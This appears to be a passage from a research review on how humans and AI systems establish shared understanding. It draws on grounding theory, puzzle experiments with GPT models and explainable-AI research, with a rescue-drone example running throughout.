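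The evidence that communication matters is strongest for facts that only one partner has. In the 2009 meta-analysis, sharing unique information was more closely related to performance than general openness was, though the two lines of research also differed in their methods. For new and changing situations, the evidence comes mainly from the roadblock experiments, in which synthetic teammates did badly when nobody could have known in advance what to expect. None of the three meta-analyses compared routine conditions with novel ones.

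## How partners establish and maintain a shared understanding

A partner can misunderstand even a message that was worth sending. If the drone warns Ines about "the cracked floor" and she thinks it means the bathroom she has just left, she will walk onto the crack anyway. Partners need a way to check whether a message had its intended effect and to clear up any misunderstanding. Clark and Brennan's account of grounding describes how people do this, and researchers have begun to use it to test language models.

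### Presentation and acceptance

In this account, adding to the common ground takes both partners. A speaker presents an utterance, and the partner accepts it by giving evidence of understanding it. The partner may ask for clarification first. Either of them may also make a repair, which means correcting or rewording an earlier utterance.

Suppose Ines sends the drone ahead on the third floor. "Check the room past the kitchen," she says, which is a presentation. The drone's map has two such rooms, so it requests clarification by asking, "Street side or courtyard side?" Ines answers, "Street side," a repair that narrows her description to one room. "Going in, I see two small beds," the drone replies. This is an acceptance, and it is useful because Ines has heard from a neighbor that two children sleep there. She accepts the drone's reply by moving on to a new presentation, "Look under the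 beds." A minute later the drone reports that there is nobody under the table. Ines can make a second repair, "Under the beds, not the table," only because the drone told her where it had looked.

A listener can give evidence of understanding by saying something like "okay", replying in a way that makes sense, or continuing to pay attention. People ordinarily look for such positive evidence rather than relying on the absence of complaints.

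In principle, each acceptance also needs to be accepted, so the exchange could continue forever, as in the generals' problem. People avoid this by stopping once they understand each other well enough for their current purpose. Clark and Brennan call this threshold the grounding criterion.

The criterion for shared understanding can differ within a single conversation. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) describes an experiment by Monk in which people worked out the layout of a bank, some of them with a shared workspace. The workspace helped people remember the arguments for their solutions but did not significantly affect how well they remembered the solutions. The suggested explanation is that people without a workspace insisted on clear agreement about solutions, which mattered most to them, but accepted an argument as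 long as nobody objected.

Clark and Brennan also propose that partners try to minimize their combined work, a principle they call least collaborative effort. It was less work for the pair if Ines said something short and let the drone ask questions than if she studied the plan and composed a perfect description of the room. For the same reason, people break a complicated message into installments and check that each one is understood before going on.

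In 1986 Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs had pairs of people arrange abstract figures in an order that only one partner knew. One speaker first gave a long description of a person ice skating with two arms stuck out in front. By the sixth round, the speaker just said "the ice skater". Fussell and Krauss found in 1992 that people often start with a minimal description, based on partly wrong assumptions about what their partner knows, and rely on feedback to improve it. This depends on the partner speaking up, because otherwise the deliberately short first description is the only instruction they get.

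### How the medium changes the cost

Grounding costs different amounts in different media. Clark and Brennan list eight properties that matter:

- whether the partners are in the same place, can see each other and can hear each other
- whether a message arrives as the sender produces it, whether both can send at once, and whether turns stay in order
- whether they can reread old messages, and edit new ones before sending them

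Face to face, Paul can with almost no effort murmur "uh-huh" while Ines talks. On a radio that carries one voice at a time, he has to wait for her to finish. Text would let Ines reread what the drone reported ten minutes ago, but she would need a free hand to type, and a misunderstanding may go unnoticed for several turns.

People shift their grounding to whichever channel supports it. Dillenbourg and colleagues observed this in 1996 when they gave pairs a text chat and a shared whiteboard. They concluded that grounding depends on the probability that a partner lacks the information, the effort of sharing it and the loss from leaving it unshared. These correspond to p, c and L in the earlier rule for deciding whether to send a message.

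Seeing a partner's work can replace a good deal of talk. If Ines watches the drone enter the right room, she needs no spoken acceptance. In experiments on bicycle repair, pairs who worked side by side were about 25 percent faster than pairs at a distance, but adding video to an audio link didn't significantly help the distant pairs. They needed to see the work area more than each other's faces. In a puzzle study by Gergle, Kraut and Fussell (2013), pairs with a shared view finished 30 to 40 percent faster. Even a small delay in the picture severely reduced its value, which matters for teams that plan to rely on a drone's video. When pairs lost the view, they made up for it by confirming more often, describing things more fully and asking more questions.

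### How a language model handled a shared puzzle

Shaikh and colleagues provided early evidence in 2024 that language models don't establish shared understanding well. *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (Lindley, Burlin and colleagues, 2026) reports that Shaikh's team had models generate turns for existing sets of dialogues and found fewer grounding acts than in the turns people produced. The models seemed to presume common ground where people would have checked it. A 2025 follow-up by Shaikh and a different group again found a gap between people and models in how often they asked for clarification. The models in the 2024 study are now long out of date, and they were writing single turns of other people's conversations, not working toward goals of their own.

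Poelitz and colleagues built a test around joint work, adapting a puzzle used by Gergle, Kraut and Fussell. A Helper sees a target pattern of four blocks and has to tell a Worker which pieces to place and where. The Worker has 24 pieces, many of them alike, but can't see the target, and the Helper can't see the available pieces. After a practice round, each pair solves four puzzles that use the same pieces in new arrangements, so agreeing on names for the pieces helps.

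Forty people each did this task by text chat with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. Twenty people were Helpers and twenty were Workers, and GPT-4.1 took the other role. In half of each set of twenty pairs, the Helper received a snapshot of the Worker's board whenever the Worker sent a message.

Pairs with the shared view matched the target exactly more often than pairs without it, as is also true of human pairs. Accuracy didn't improve over the four puzzles in either condition, even though the same pieces recurred. Pairs without the view didn't compensate by talking more, and used about as many words as pairs with it.

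Poelitz and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.2, label each message as a presentation, clarification, repair or acceptance. When a person was the Helper and GPT-4.1 the Worker, clarifications and repairs were significantly rarer without the shared view than with it, and acceptances dominated. Human pairs in the earlier research had instead checked their understanding more when they lacked the shared view.

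In one exchange without the shared view, a person following GPT-4.1's instructions asked whether a placement was right. GPT-4.1 replied that it couldn't see the board and went straight on to the next piece. It could at least have described the piece again. In another session, a person told GPT-4.1 to rotate a piece by 90 degrees after placing it. In the next puzzle, GPT-4.1 placed the same piece unrotated, and the person had to repeat the correction.

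Even with the shared view, some apparent progress was misleading. As a Worker, GPT-4.1 asked for clarification less often as the puzzles went on, which between people would suggest growing understanding, but its human Helpers still had to make many repairs. Human Workers also asked fewer questions over time, and Poelitz and colleagues speculate that they gave up because the model didn't build on the exchange. People's expectations may also have contributed, since Corti and Gillespie found in 2016 that people were less likely to repair a misunderstanding when they believed their partner was an AI.

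The pairs developed some shared names, mostly by people adopting terms that GPT-4.1 used. People moved quickly to short forms like "the checkerboard", while GPT-4.1 kept repeating "the pink piece with a checkerboard pattern". GPT-4.1 also mentioned the identification numbers that its software needed to move the pieces, and some people used these in instructions such as "put ID0 on 0,0". This saved typing, but they had to look up or remember the numbers.

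With ten people in each group, the experiment could have missed moderate effects, including some learning. It also had no human pairs for comparison. The expectations came from earlier experiments, many of which used speech, so the use of text chat may explain some of the differences. Still, people who work with such systems report similar one-sidedness. Vishwarupe, Jirotka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 designers, developers and other practitioners for *The Collaboration Gap in Human-AI Work*. They concluded that much back-and-forth with a language model only looks like partnership, because the person has to work out what went wrong and redirect the model. Some teams asked the model to restate its assumptions or summarize the state of the task so they could check how it had interpreted what they said.

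### How often newer models ask

A follow-up study, *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), replayed about 550 recorded instructions to GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Each model saw the conversation so far, the latest instruction, and the board and pieces, shown as images or written descriptions. It could place a piece or reply in some other way.

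| Model | Asked for clarification, images | Asked for clarification, text | Correct placements, images | Correct placements, text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.5% | 1.6% | 52.9% | 66.0% |
| GPT-5 | 16.7% | 23.8% | 58.4% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.2% | 8.8% | 66.7% | 70.1% |

Correct placements are given as a share of the turns on which the model placed a piece in both formats. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, was wrong on about a third of its placements from images and asked a question on 6 percent of instructions. It asked much less often than the older GPT-5, so newer models don't always ask more. With images, GPT-5 asked on 22 percent of turns where the original Worker had chosen the wrong piece and 11 percent of turns where the Worker had chosen the right one. With text, there was no significant difference. GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are all OpenAI models, and only GPT-4.1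 worked with people live. The two puzzle studies include nothing newer than GPT-5.5.

A model might fail to ask because it has no sign that anything is unclear. To test this, Poelitz and colleagues made a separate request in which the model had to divide its belief among the 24 pieces. They measured how spread out the answer was by its entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability the model gives to piece i. H is 0 if the model puts everything on one piece, 0.69 if it splits its belief evenly between two, and 3.18 if it spreads it evenly over all 24.

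The models did respond differently to vague instructions. As the researchers changed the wording in steps from a full description with an identification number to "Place the next piece", H rose from 1.29 to 2.77, and GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 became much more likely to place nothing.

When the researchers added pieces that resembled the target, the error rate rose from 19 to 50 percent but H hardly changed. The models tended to favor one look-alike instead of dividing their belief among them. A model that puts 80 percent on the wrong spiral can have the same H as one that puts 80 percent on the right spiral, because H measures how spread out the belief is, not whether it is correct. H was therefore a weak indicator of error. In a randomly chosen pair of one wrong and one right placement, H was higher for the wrong one 55 to 66 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

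This would be a serious problem for the search team because the drone might detect that "check a room" is vague but still fly into the wrong one of two nearly identical bedrooms without asking for clarification.

### Why repeating the words is weak evidence

If the Worker doesn't ask, the Helper may still catch the mistake from what the Worker says next. But the recorded Workers often repeated the Helper's description. If Ines had said "the room past the kitchen" and the drone had answered, "Searching the room past the kitchen," she couldn't have told which of the two rooms it was searching, because the answer would be true in either.

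A reply is evidence of understanding only if it is more probable when the partner has understood than when it hasn't. The strength of the evidence is the ratio

P(reply | understood) / P(reply | misunderstood).

If the drone repeats every instruction whichever room it picks, the ratio is 1, and the repetition doesn't help Ines work out which room the drone is in. "I see two small beds" tells her more because the drone would probably not say it in the other room.

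Paul's repetition of "down two meters" before he moves the winch is still useful because it shows whether he heard the words. But repetition doesn't show what a partner thinks the words refer to, and with two pink spirals on the table, the mistake will be about which one is meant.

Poelitz and colleagues tested what kind of reply would help. They showed 210 people recorded exchanges from puzzles in which the Helper couldn't see the board, and asked them to judge the Worker's latest move as if they were the Helper. They could accept the move, ask for a change, ask for an explanation or give a more specific instruction. The Worker, GPT-4.1, had picked the right piece only about 36 percent of the time in these puzzles. Each person saw one of five versions:

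| What the judge saw | Accepted correct moves | Accepted wrong moves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original message | 79% | 78% |
| Message plus a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| Description plus hedges placed using the right answers | 74% | 36% |
| Description plus hedges placed using the model's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% |
| Original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

With the original messages, people couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones. A precise description gave them something to compare with the target. It cut their acceptance of wrong moves by 21 percentage points without affecting their acceptance of correct ones, even though they thought the Worker sounded just as confident as before.

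The researchers then added hedges (expressions of doubt) to about half of the wrong moves and none of the correct ones. With these hedges, people judged about as well as those who could see the board. But no real system could hedge like this, because it would need a way to identify which of its moves were wrong.

The hedges that a real system could produce, which appeared whenever H passed a threshold, didn't significantly improve judgments over the description alone. Of the 42 moves that were hedged, 29 (69 percent) were wrong. Since about 64 percent of all placements in these puzzles were wrong, hedging at random would have picked out wrong moves nearly as well. Acceptance of correct moves dropped from 87 to 49 percent when they were hedged.

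This result reflects the poor signal more than hedging itself. On the turns used for this experiment, GPT-4.1's stated belief was no better than chance at separating right placements from wrong ones, although it had done somewhat better on the full set. A model whose stated belief better tracked its errors might get closer to the 36 percent. The judges also couldn't hold a conversation. In live work, a person could ask "which pink one?" and get an answer, though, as happened with GPT-4.1, the answer might not clear up the problem.

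### When the system asks first

Training can change how much a model does to build common ground. Poelitz and colleagues cite 2025 work by Wu and colleagues on CollabLLM, in which adapting a model to do more of this improved its collaboration with people. Commercial assistants have also begun to ask clarifying questions before they answer. But models' failure to ask questions is only part of the problem, so these changes don't fully solve it.

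Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, studied how an AI assistant's questions affect the person who answers them. They had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing an apartment or planning a trip. For half of them, the assistant asked two questions about their preferences before it answered. Each person handled three decisions, and two of the assistant's three answers broke a requirement stated in the task.

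In one task, the person needed a smart lock installed within a week. The assistant might ask whether they wanted to install it themselves. In a flawed answer, it would follow that choice but recommend a lock that took two weeks to arrive. The researchers prepared all the answers in advance so that both groups received the same kinds of mistakes.

People who had answered questions felt that the assistant understood their needs better and were more satisfied with it. They spent an average of 55 seconds reading its answer, compared with 81 seconds in the other group. They accepted 60 percent of the answers unchanged, while the other group accepted 46 percent.

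Acceptance rose by similar amounts for correct answers (from 61 to 76 percent) and flawed ones (from 39 to 52 percent). People were more likely to accept a flawed answer when the mistake was in a part of the decision the assistant had asked about (60 percent) than when it was in a part it hadn't asked about (43 percent).

People probably applied the grounding criterion too broadly. The assistant had asked about installation and used what they said, so installation seemed settled. But the exchange had established only that the assistant knew their preference, not that the lock would arrive on time. Zheng and colleagues point out that their data also fit another explanation, that an answer tailored to someone's stated preference looks better and gets less scrutiny. Their experiment can't distinguish between the two. Participants' general trust in the assistant didn't differ significantly between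 the groups, so the change seems to have been specific to the task.

The experiment held the number of mistakes fixed, so it doesn't show that assistants should stop asking clarifying questions, which are meant to prevent mistakes. On these figures, if the questions reduced the assistant's errors by a quarter, people would accept the same number of flawed answers with or without the questions, since 0.75 × 52 percent is 39 percent. Whether questions prevent that many errors will depend on the system and the task. Asking "street side or courtyard side?" prevents the mistake the drone was about to make, but asking Ines whether she prefers to search bedrooms or kitchens first wouldn't stop the drone from misjudging a floor, and might make her less inclined to check.

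### When a shared understanding goes out of date

So far the partners have been in one conversation, but a search may last for days, and people now give AI agents work that runs for weeks through shared folders and plans. Suppose a crew clears the rubble from the east stairwell overnight, but the red mark is still on the map on the second morning. Ines knows the stairwell is clear because she walked past it. The drone relies on the map, so it keeps taking the long way around. The team properly grounded the fact that the stairwell was blocked when that was true, but has not updated the record since.

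Lindley and colleagues use the term coordination continuity for the extent to which collaborators keep a workable basis for interdependent action as the work goes on. They describe its loss and recovery as a cycle. A team builds a shared understanding and acts on it. Its members' interpretations then drift apart, partly because their actions have changed the situation, and the team has to rebuild that understanding. Some drift is harmless, and a team that stopped to correct every difference would get little done. They suggest rebuilding at what they call consequential moments, when an action depends on a record that may be out of date and a mistake would be hard to undo or would spread to others. A shift handover would usually qualify. They illustrate the cycle with three groups they followed in 2026.

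A small scientific team kept its notes, definitions and earlier work in a shared repository that its agents could read. Before an analysis, an agent asked the team structured questions one at a time. Three people gave different answers to one question, and until then they hadn't known they disagreed. They reached a common view through discussion, but much of that discussion never entered the agent's instructions. When team members later handed over code an agent had written, they often didn't pass on the reasons for it.

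Seven members of a machine-learning research team said they planned by the quarter and in two-week stretches. Between meetings, they believed they shared an objective but had slightly different ideas of what would count as success, and nobody noticed until the next meeting. They said agents made this worse by producing more work than any one person could follow.

The third group was the authors themselves. They stored goals, specifications and meeting transcripts where both people and agents could consult them. The agents looked at the goals first, but the authors often changed their minds while working or talking without updating the written goals. Their newer thinking was somewhere in 186 transcripts, or in conversations with agents that nobody had saved to the shared record.

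This plausibly happens in many teams, but the evidence can't show how often, or how it affects the work. The groups were small, one of them was the authors' own, and AI tools helped analyze the interviews. Nobody measured whether drift made the work worse or rebuilding made it better. The authors drew their account partly from these cases and say they haven't yet tested it on new ones. Lindley and Poelitz, both at Microsoft Research, also worked on the two puzzle studies, so a good part of the recent evidence on grounding with AI comes from one group.

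Research on context files, which give an agent background about a project, offers some outside support for the view that access to a record is not enough. Lindley and colleagues report that Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) found that these files made agents more expensive to run and didn't generally improve their success. If missing information were the main obstacle, the files should have helped a lot. However, they could also fail for other reasons, such as repeating what the agent would have found by itself, so the finding doesn't show that outdated or misread information was the problem.

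## Why communication by AI systems is discussed as explainable AI

Grounding takes work from both partners. However, researchers who study what an AI system should tell the people it works with more often ask how the system should explain itself. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, and computer scientists who built programs that gave advice both came to frame the question this way while working on different problems.

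### Team players and transparent displays

In 2004 the psychologist Gary Klein and four colleagues published ten challenges for making automation a "team player", based on how people work together. Human teammates agree, usually without saying so, to keep the work going and to warn each other if they can't do their part. A machine on such a team would have to make its status and intentions obvious, interpret its partners' signals about their own, negotiate goals, help direct attention and limit the effort that coordination takes. Its partners would also have to be able to predict and direct it. Nearly all of this involves communication, but explaining a decision isn't one of the ten challenges.

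Ten years later Matthew Johnson and colleagues, including two of Klein's co-authors, reduced such requirements to three. Observability means Ines can find out what the drone is doing and what it has recorded. Predictability means she can rely on its behavior enough to plan around it. Directability means she can change what it does, and it can influence what she does. These ideas are still in use. The 2026 paper *A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation* lists mutual predictability, common ground and directability among the things a capable system needs before it counts as a teammate.

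Explanations help with the first two. If the drone tells Ines that it left a room because the floor sagged, she learns what it detected and can guess what it will do at the next sagging floor. Explanations do little for directability, because she may understand why the drone is leaving and still have no way to make it stay.

Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory asked a narrower question, which was what an operator's display should show. Their 2014 model defines transparency as a property of the interface: how well it lets an operator understand a system's intentions, performance, plans and reasoning. As *System Transparency in Shared Autonomy*, a 2018 review, describes it, the model takes Endsley's three levels of situation awareness and assigns information to each:

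1. To support perception, the display shows the system's current state, goals, plans and progress. The drone is mapping apartment 3C, will go to the stairwell next and has 40 percent of its battery left.
2. To support comprehension, it shows the system's reasoning and limitations. The drone is skipping the bathroom because the doorway is too narrow for its rotors.
3. To support projection, it shows predictions and the chances of success or failure. The drone expects to finish the floor in four minutes, with a one-in-five chance of having to turn back first.

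Only the second level is explanation in the ordinary sense. The National Academies committee describes an experiment by Mercado and colleagues (2016) that compared the levels by having people accept or reject an agent's recommendations. Adding the agent's reasoning to the basic status information increased correct acceptances by 11 percent and correct rejections by 12 percent. Adding its uncertainty as well increased correct acceptances by only 2 percent but correct rejections by another 14 percent, so knowing how unsure the agent was helped people catch bad recommendations about as much as knowing its reasons.

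The effect on situation awareness, which the model was designed to support, is less certain. Only nine of the 17 studies covered in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a 2022 review, measured situation awareness. Transparency improved it in some of the nine and had no effect in others.

### From expert systems to DARPA

Computer scientists had been working on explanation for much longer. MYCIN, an early expert system that recommended treatments for infections, could answer a doctor's question by listing the rules it had applied. According to the National Academies committee, this helped people trust the program and see how it reasoned, but the approach rested on a narrow idea of what people want from an explanation. Chakraborti and colleagues later called the extreme cases "soliloquies", in which the system recites everything that led to its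 conclusion. They proposed model reconciliation instead, in which the system tells a person only the differences between their model and its own that they need to know to understand its choice.

Neural networks made the problem harder because they contain no readable list of rules. In 2017 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, began a four-year program on explainable AI. It funded eleven teams to build systems that could explain themselves and a twelfth to study the psychology of explanation. The stated goal was for people to understand, appropriately trust and effectively manage a new generation of "artificially intelligent partners". The program assumed a chain of effects:

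explanation → better mental model of the system → better performance and more appropriate trust.

Researchers can test each part of the chain separately. They can ask people whether an explanation satisfies them, check whether they can now predict the system, and measure how well they do the task with its help. (The results have been mixed, as *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation*, a 2026 paper, points out.)

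DARPA's chain closely resembles team researchers' argument for communication, but it replaces communication with explanation, and the team's shared knowledge with one person's model of one system. The resemblance is probably not a coincidence, because Klein and Robert Hoffman, who co-wrote the 2004 list, worked on the psychology team. DARPA's narrower version leaves out what the person and the system each know about the situation, and what the system knows about the person.

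The program's own examples also differed from a search team, because neither involved a person who had to coordinate with the system from one moment to the next. In one, an intelligence analyst needs to know why a system has flagged some activity for investigation. In the other, someone testing a new autonomous vehicle needs to know why it acted as it did to decide how to use it on later missions.

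### Miller's account of explanation

Tim Miller, a computer scientist, objected that most explainable AI researchers relied on their own intuitions about what makes an explanation good. In a 2019 review, he collected what philosophers and psychologists had found about how people explain things to each other. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)*, summarize him as concluding that explanations should be contrastive, selective and social.

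A contrastive explanation gives the reason one thing happened rather than another. When Ines asks the drone why it searched the kitchen, she probably means "rather than the bedroom, where the neighbor said the children sleep". Even a complete account of why kitchens are worth searching would not answer her question. She doesn't state the alternative, so the drone has to infer it.

Explanations are selective because nearly every event has more causes than a listener wants to hear. The drone's route depended on its battery, the width of the doors, the order of rooms on its map and hundreds of other values. If the bedroom door was shut, that fact alone probably answers her question.

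The third feature is that people explain things to somebody, usually in conversation. A good explainer considers what the listener already believes, and the listener can ask a follow-up question or object. If the drone reports that the bedroom door was shut, Ines may reply that the neighbor saw it open this morning, which is useful to the drone too.

Miller also found that people generally care more about causes than about probabilities, and Gao and colleagues report that users prefer explanations they can use in their work over technical detail or probability estimates. This is in some tension with Mercado's finding that information about uncertainty helped people reject bad recommendations. The explanations people prefer may not be the ones that help them catch mistakes.

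In Miller's account, explanation is much closer to grounding. When the listener can reply "that's not what I meant", an explanation needs clarification, repair and acceptance, like any other conversation. This makes it easier to treat research on explainable AI as research on communication in general.

### How reviews of the field divide it

Gao and colleagues point out that communication runs both ways, but that how AI systems should communicate with people is "often discussed in terms of explainability and transparency". The communication section of their own chapter is also mostly about these two topics, after briefly covering speech, text, gestures and updates that a system sends unprompted.

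Madison, Novoseller and colleagues (2024) use the heading "Communication through Explainable AI and Shared Mental Models" in *Scalable Interactive Machine Learning for Future Command and Control*. They reason that because a military staff member may have to give reasons and evidence for a recommendation, an AI system will have to do the same. They are particularly concerned with systems trained by reinforcement learning, which can quickly work through many possible sequences of decisions but produce policies that people find hard to explain or justify.

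Other reviewers separate the two topics. In *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way*, Berretta, Tausch and colleagues (2023) mapped 299 recent papers, placing those that cited the same work close together. An algorithm then divided the map into five clusters. One, with 55 papers, is about explainability. None is about communication as such. The closest is a cluster of 75 papers on robots, mostly concerned with safety, in which communication, including physical contact, is one important factor.

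The most central papers in the explainability cluster all reported laboratory experiments in which an AI system helped a person make a decision. They usually described the system as an assistant or adviser and seldom as a team member. This may largely explain why communication is discussed as explainable AI. If a system only makes recommendations, and the person has time to think about them, it has little to communicate beyond the recommendation, its confidence and its reasons.

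The map is not strong evidence that explainability and communication are separate fields. Berretta and colleagues read only the most connected tenth of papers in each cluster and the most connected papers overall, and they found the clusters harder to tell apart than they had expected.

*From testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 104 empirical studies published between 2015 and 2025 and gave each one a primary topic. Explainability and transparency, defined as information for users about an AI system's reasoning or state, was the primary topic of 13 studies. Communication, defined as how people and AI systems exchange information for teamwork, was the primary topic of eight. Performance was the largest category with 24, followed by trust with 15. The reviewers acknowledge that the topics overlap. Because each study could have only one primary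 topic, the counts make the topics look more separate than they are.

Still, the communication and explainability studies examined different things. In one communication study, on remotely piloted aircraft, the effective teams kept to a stable order of who talked to whom, while strict timing made little difference. In another, researchers degraded the radio links of simulated space missions, and the more resilient teams reorganized and recovered faster. Neither result depends on anyone giving a reason for a decision. In an explainability study, by contrast, short explanations from a robot helped novices but slowed experts down. In both groups of studies, though, people wanted a system to say less once a routine was established and to explain itself when something called for it, such as low confidence or a risky action.

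### Does opacity create the need to communicate?

The argument for discussing communication as explanation is roughly that AI systems are opaque, so the people who work with them have deficient mental models of them. People with deficient models trust a system too much or too little and coordinate badly with it, so on this argument the system must explain itself. *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI*, a 2020 paper on military decisions, makes a version of this argument and adds that the system should also report its uncertainty, so that people learn the limits of its knowledge.

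An opaque system need not leave people with a deficient model of it, because people can predict many things whose workings they can't see, as Ines does with the drone's return on a low battery. The National Academies committee has a better reason to worry: systems that keep learning will change after people have got used to them. If an update makes the drone turn back earlier, Ines's predictions from experience will be wrong.

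But even if her model of the drone is poor, it doesn't follow that explanation is the main thing the drone owes her. Let x stand for everything the drone has observed and f for the policy by which it chooses. Its action is then

a = f(x).

Ines can fail to predict a because she doesn't know f or because she doesn't know x. Opacity is a problem with f. Suppose she wrote the drone's software herself and f is a short list of rules that she knows by heart. The drone flies ahead and films a crack in the next floor. Ines hasn't seen the crack, so she can't predict that the drone will turn back. Worse, she may walk onto the crack herself. She needs x for her own decisions, whatever the drone does, so even a drone with no opacity would have a lot to tell her.

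Explanations of an AI system's behavior and reports about its surroundings are easy to confuse because one sentence can supply both. When a drone tells Ines, "I left because the floor was sagging," she can learn about a rule the drone follows and about the floor. If she already knows the rule, the sentence is useful to her only as a report about the floor.

Other messages in a search team do different work again:

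| Message | Example from the drone | What Ines learns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explanation | "I left because the floor was sagging." | How the drone chooses, and often a fact about the building |
| Status report | "Mapping 3C, battery at 40 percent." | What the drone is doing now |
| Warning | "The floor ahead of you is cracked." | What may be about to happen to her |
| Request | "Please open this door." | What the drone needs from her |
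| Commitment | "I'll wait at the west landing." | What she can count on the drone to do |
| Acknowledgement | "West landing, the one with the broken window." | What the drone took her to mean |

Chen's three levels cover the explanation, the status report and some warnings, but they have no obvious place for a request or an acknowledgement. An explanation can sometimes replace a request. If the drone says it is hovering because the door is shut, Ines may work out that she should open it. But she may also think the drone is only telling her about a delay.

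A commitment differs from a prediction. If the drone only predicts that it will be at the west landing, it may leave as soon as its plan changes. If it commits to waiting there, its software has to store the promise and weigh it against reasons to move, or at least warn Ines before breaking it. She could understand the drone's policy perfectly and still want the commitment, because the policy may depend on things neither of them has seen yet.

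### Which way explanations run, and when

In this research, the machine nearly always does the explaining. The National Academies committee calls explanations from people to machines understudied and says that their benefits have yet to be established. Ines might tell the drone that she is searching bedrooms first because the earthquake struck at night. The drone could then also prioritize bedrooms, including those on floors she hasn't mentioned.

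Some models include communication from people to the AI system. Gao and colleagues describe one that Lyons proposed in 2013, in which people should also make the team's tasks and their own state visible to the system. Madison and colleagues discuss how a machine might form a model of what a commander wants. In the approach they describe, the AI system puts the commander's intent into a form it can use and then checks its understanding with the commander. This check is part of what Clark and Brennan call grounding. The commander learns how the system interpreted the order, which is different from learning why the system did something.

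Explanation also differs from much of a team's communication in its timing. The National Academies committee, which Endsley chaired, divides transparency into display transparency, which gives a person a real-time understanding of what the system is doing, and explainability, which provides the reasoning behind an action or recommendation afterward. In fast-moving work, the committee expects explanations to improve people's mental models for future decisions, while immediate decisions will depend mainly on the live display. When people have time to consider a recommendation, both can affect the decision directly. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures*, a 2025 paper, makes a similar distinction.

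During the search, Ines needs to know that the drone is leaving in two minutes. That evening, she can review its recordings and learn that it mistakes warm mattresses for people. Knowing about the mattresses may help her more over a month of searches, but it would have distracted her on the stairs.

The division isn't strict. Chen's second level puts reasons on a live display, and in Mercado's experiment those reasons helped people decide whether to accept a recommendation. The committee also notes that a system can anticipate a question and give its reasons with a decision or before announcing it. But it cites Christopher Miller, who argued in 2021 that people in demanding military work will be too busy to review a system's performance as it happens, so they must get the information beforehand in training and briefings or afterwards in a debriefing. The committee treats the best timing as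 an open question, but neither side expects people to absorb long explanations while the work is under way.

### The cost of a broader definition

Defenders of the framing can reply that this view of explanation is too narrow. If explanation is a conversation, as Tim Miller argues, it goes both ways and includes questions, corrections and acknowledgements. The National Academies committee likewise recommends explanations that both parties can guide until they are satisfied. Berretta and colleagues cite a definition under which a system is explainable if someone gives a person information that enables that person to understand the system in a certain context. A battery reading also counts as an explanation under this definition.

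The reply is right that a good explanation often depends on other kinds of communication. The drone can't tell Ines why it chose the kitchen unless it finds out which alternative she means. But this doesn't make all communication explanation. When the drone asks her to open a door, the request succeeds if she opens it, even if she understands the drone no better afterwards.

Calling all of these messages explanations also makes it harder to judge whether a message is good. Researchers judge an explanation by whether it matches the process that produced the decision and whether it helps the listener understand that process. Warnings have to come in time and not be false alarms too often. A commitment is good if the drone keeps it, and an acknowledgement is good if it would have been different had the drone misunderstood. A drone could explain its decisions very well and do badly at everything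 else. If all of these count as explanation, readers can't tell from a high "explainability" score which of them the drone can do.

The same problem affects the interpretation of experiments. Under explainability and transparency, Kargarnovin and colleagues discuss a study in which people and an AI system worked in the same evolving workspace. Teams whose members could see each other's actions and progress there reported more trust and cohesion, and performed better, than teams whose information was kept apart. The reviewers recognize that this visibility helped even without much explanation. But a reader who saw only the category would probably take the result as evidence for systems that give reasons. A designer who read it that way might add a written justification to every move, although the teams had benefited from the shared view.

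## Explaining to a particular person: what the system must know about its partner

Suppose the drone tells Ines that it is going south because the north corridor is blocked. If she thought the north corridor was open, this answers her question. If she watched it collapse an hour ago and wants to know why the drone isn't going west, the same true sentence is useless. To choose what to say, the drone needs to estimate what she already believes.

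People routinely fit their explanations to what they think the listener knows. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, give the example of a physician who explains a diagnosis more technically to a colleague than to a patient. Merry, Riddle and Warren (2021) complain in *A mental models approach for defining explainable artificial intelligence* that definitions of explainable AI often leave out the listener. Computer scientists tend to count a regression model as explainable because anyone can read its formula. Doctors with the right training can interpret a small medical regression model, but many of their patients would need help. Merry and colleagues want any claim of explainability to specify the audience, the language and the purpose.

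That is an improvement, but an audience is still a group. Ines and Paul are both rescuers, but they may believe different things about the north corridor.

### Model reconciliation

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) works out what is needed to explain a plan to a particular person. It studies planners, which are programs that search for the sequence of actions that reaches a goal with the least use of a resource such as time. A planner's model contains the starting situation, the goal and the available actions, including what each action requires, what it changes and how much of the resource it uses.

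The method needs two models. Mᴿ is the system's own, and Mᴴ is its estimate of the model the person has in mind. Write C(π, M) for the cost of plan π according to model M, and C*(M) for the cost of the cheapest plan in that model. The system has chosen a plan π* that is the cheapest in Mᴿ. The person will find it odd if

C(π*, Mᴴ) > C*(Mᴴ),

which means that in her model some other plan would be cheaper.

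The system could avoid the problem by doing what the person expects, but that may cost more or be impossible. Otherwise it has to change her model. An explanation is then a set of changes to Mᴴ, each of which brings it closer to Mᴿ. Call the result M′. The explanation is complete if

C(π*, M′) = C*(M′),

so that no other plan looks better to her any more. Model reconciliation looks for the smallest set of changes that achieves this and leaves all the other differences alone.

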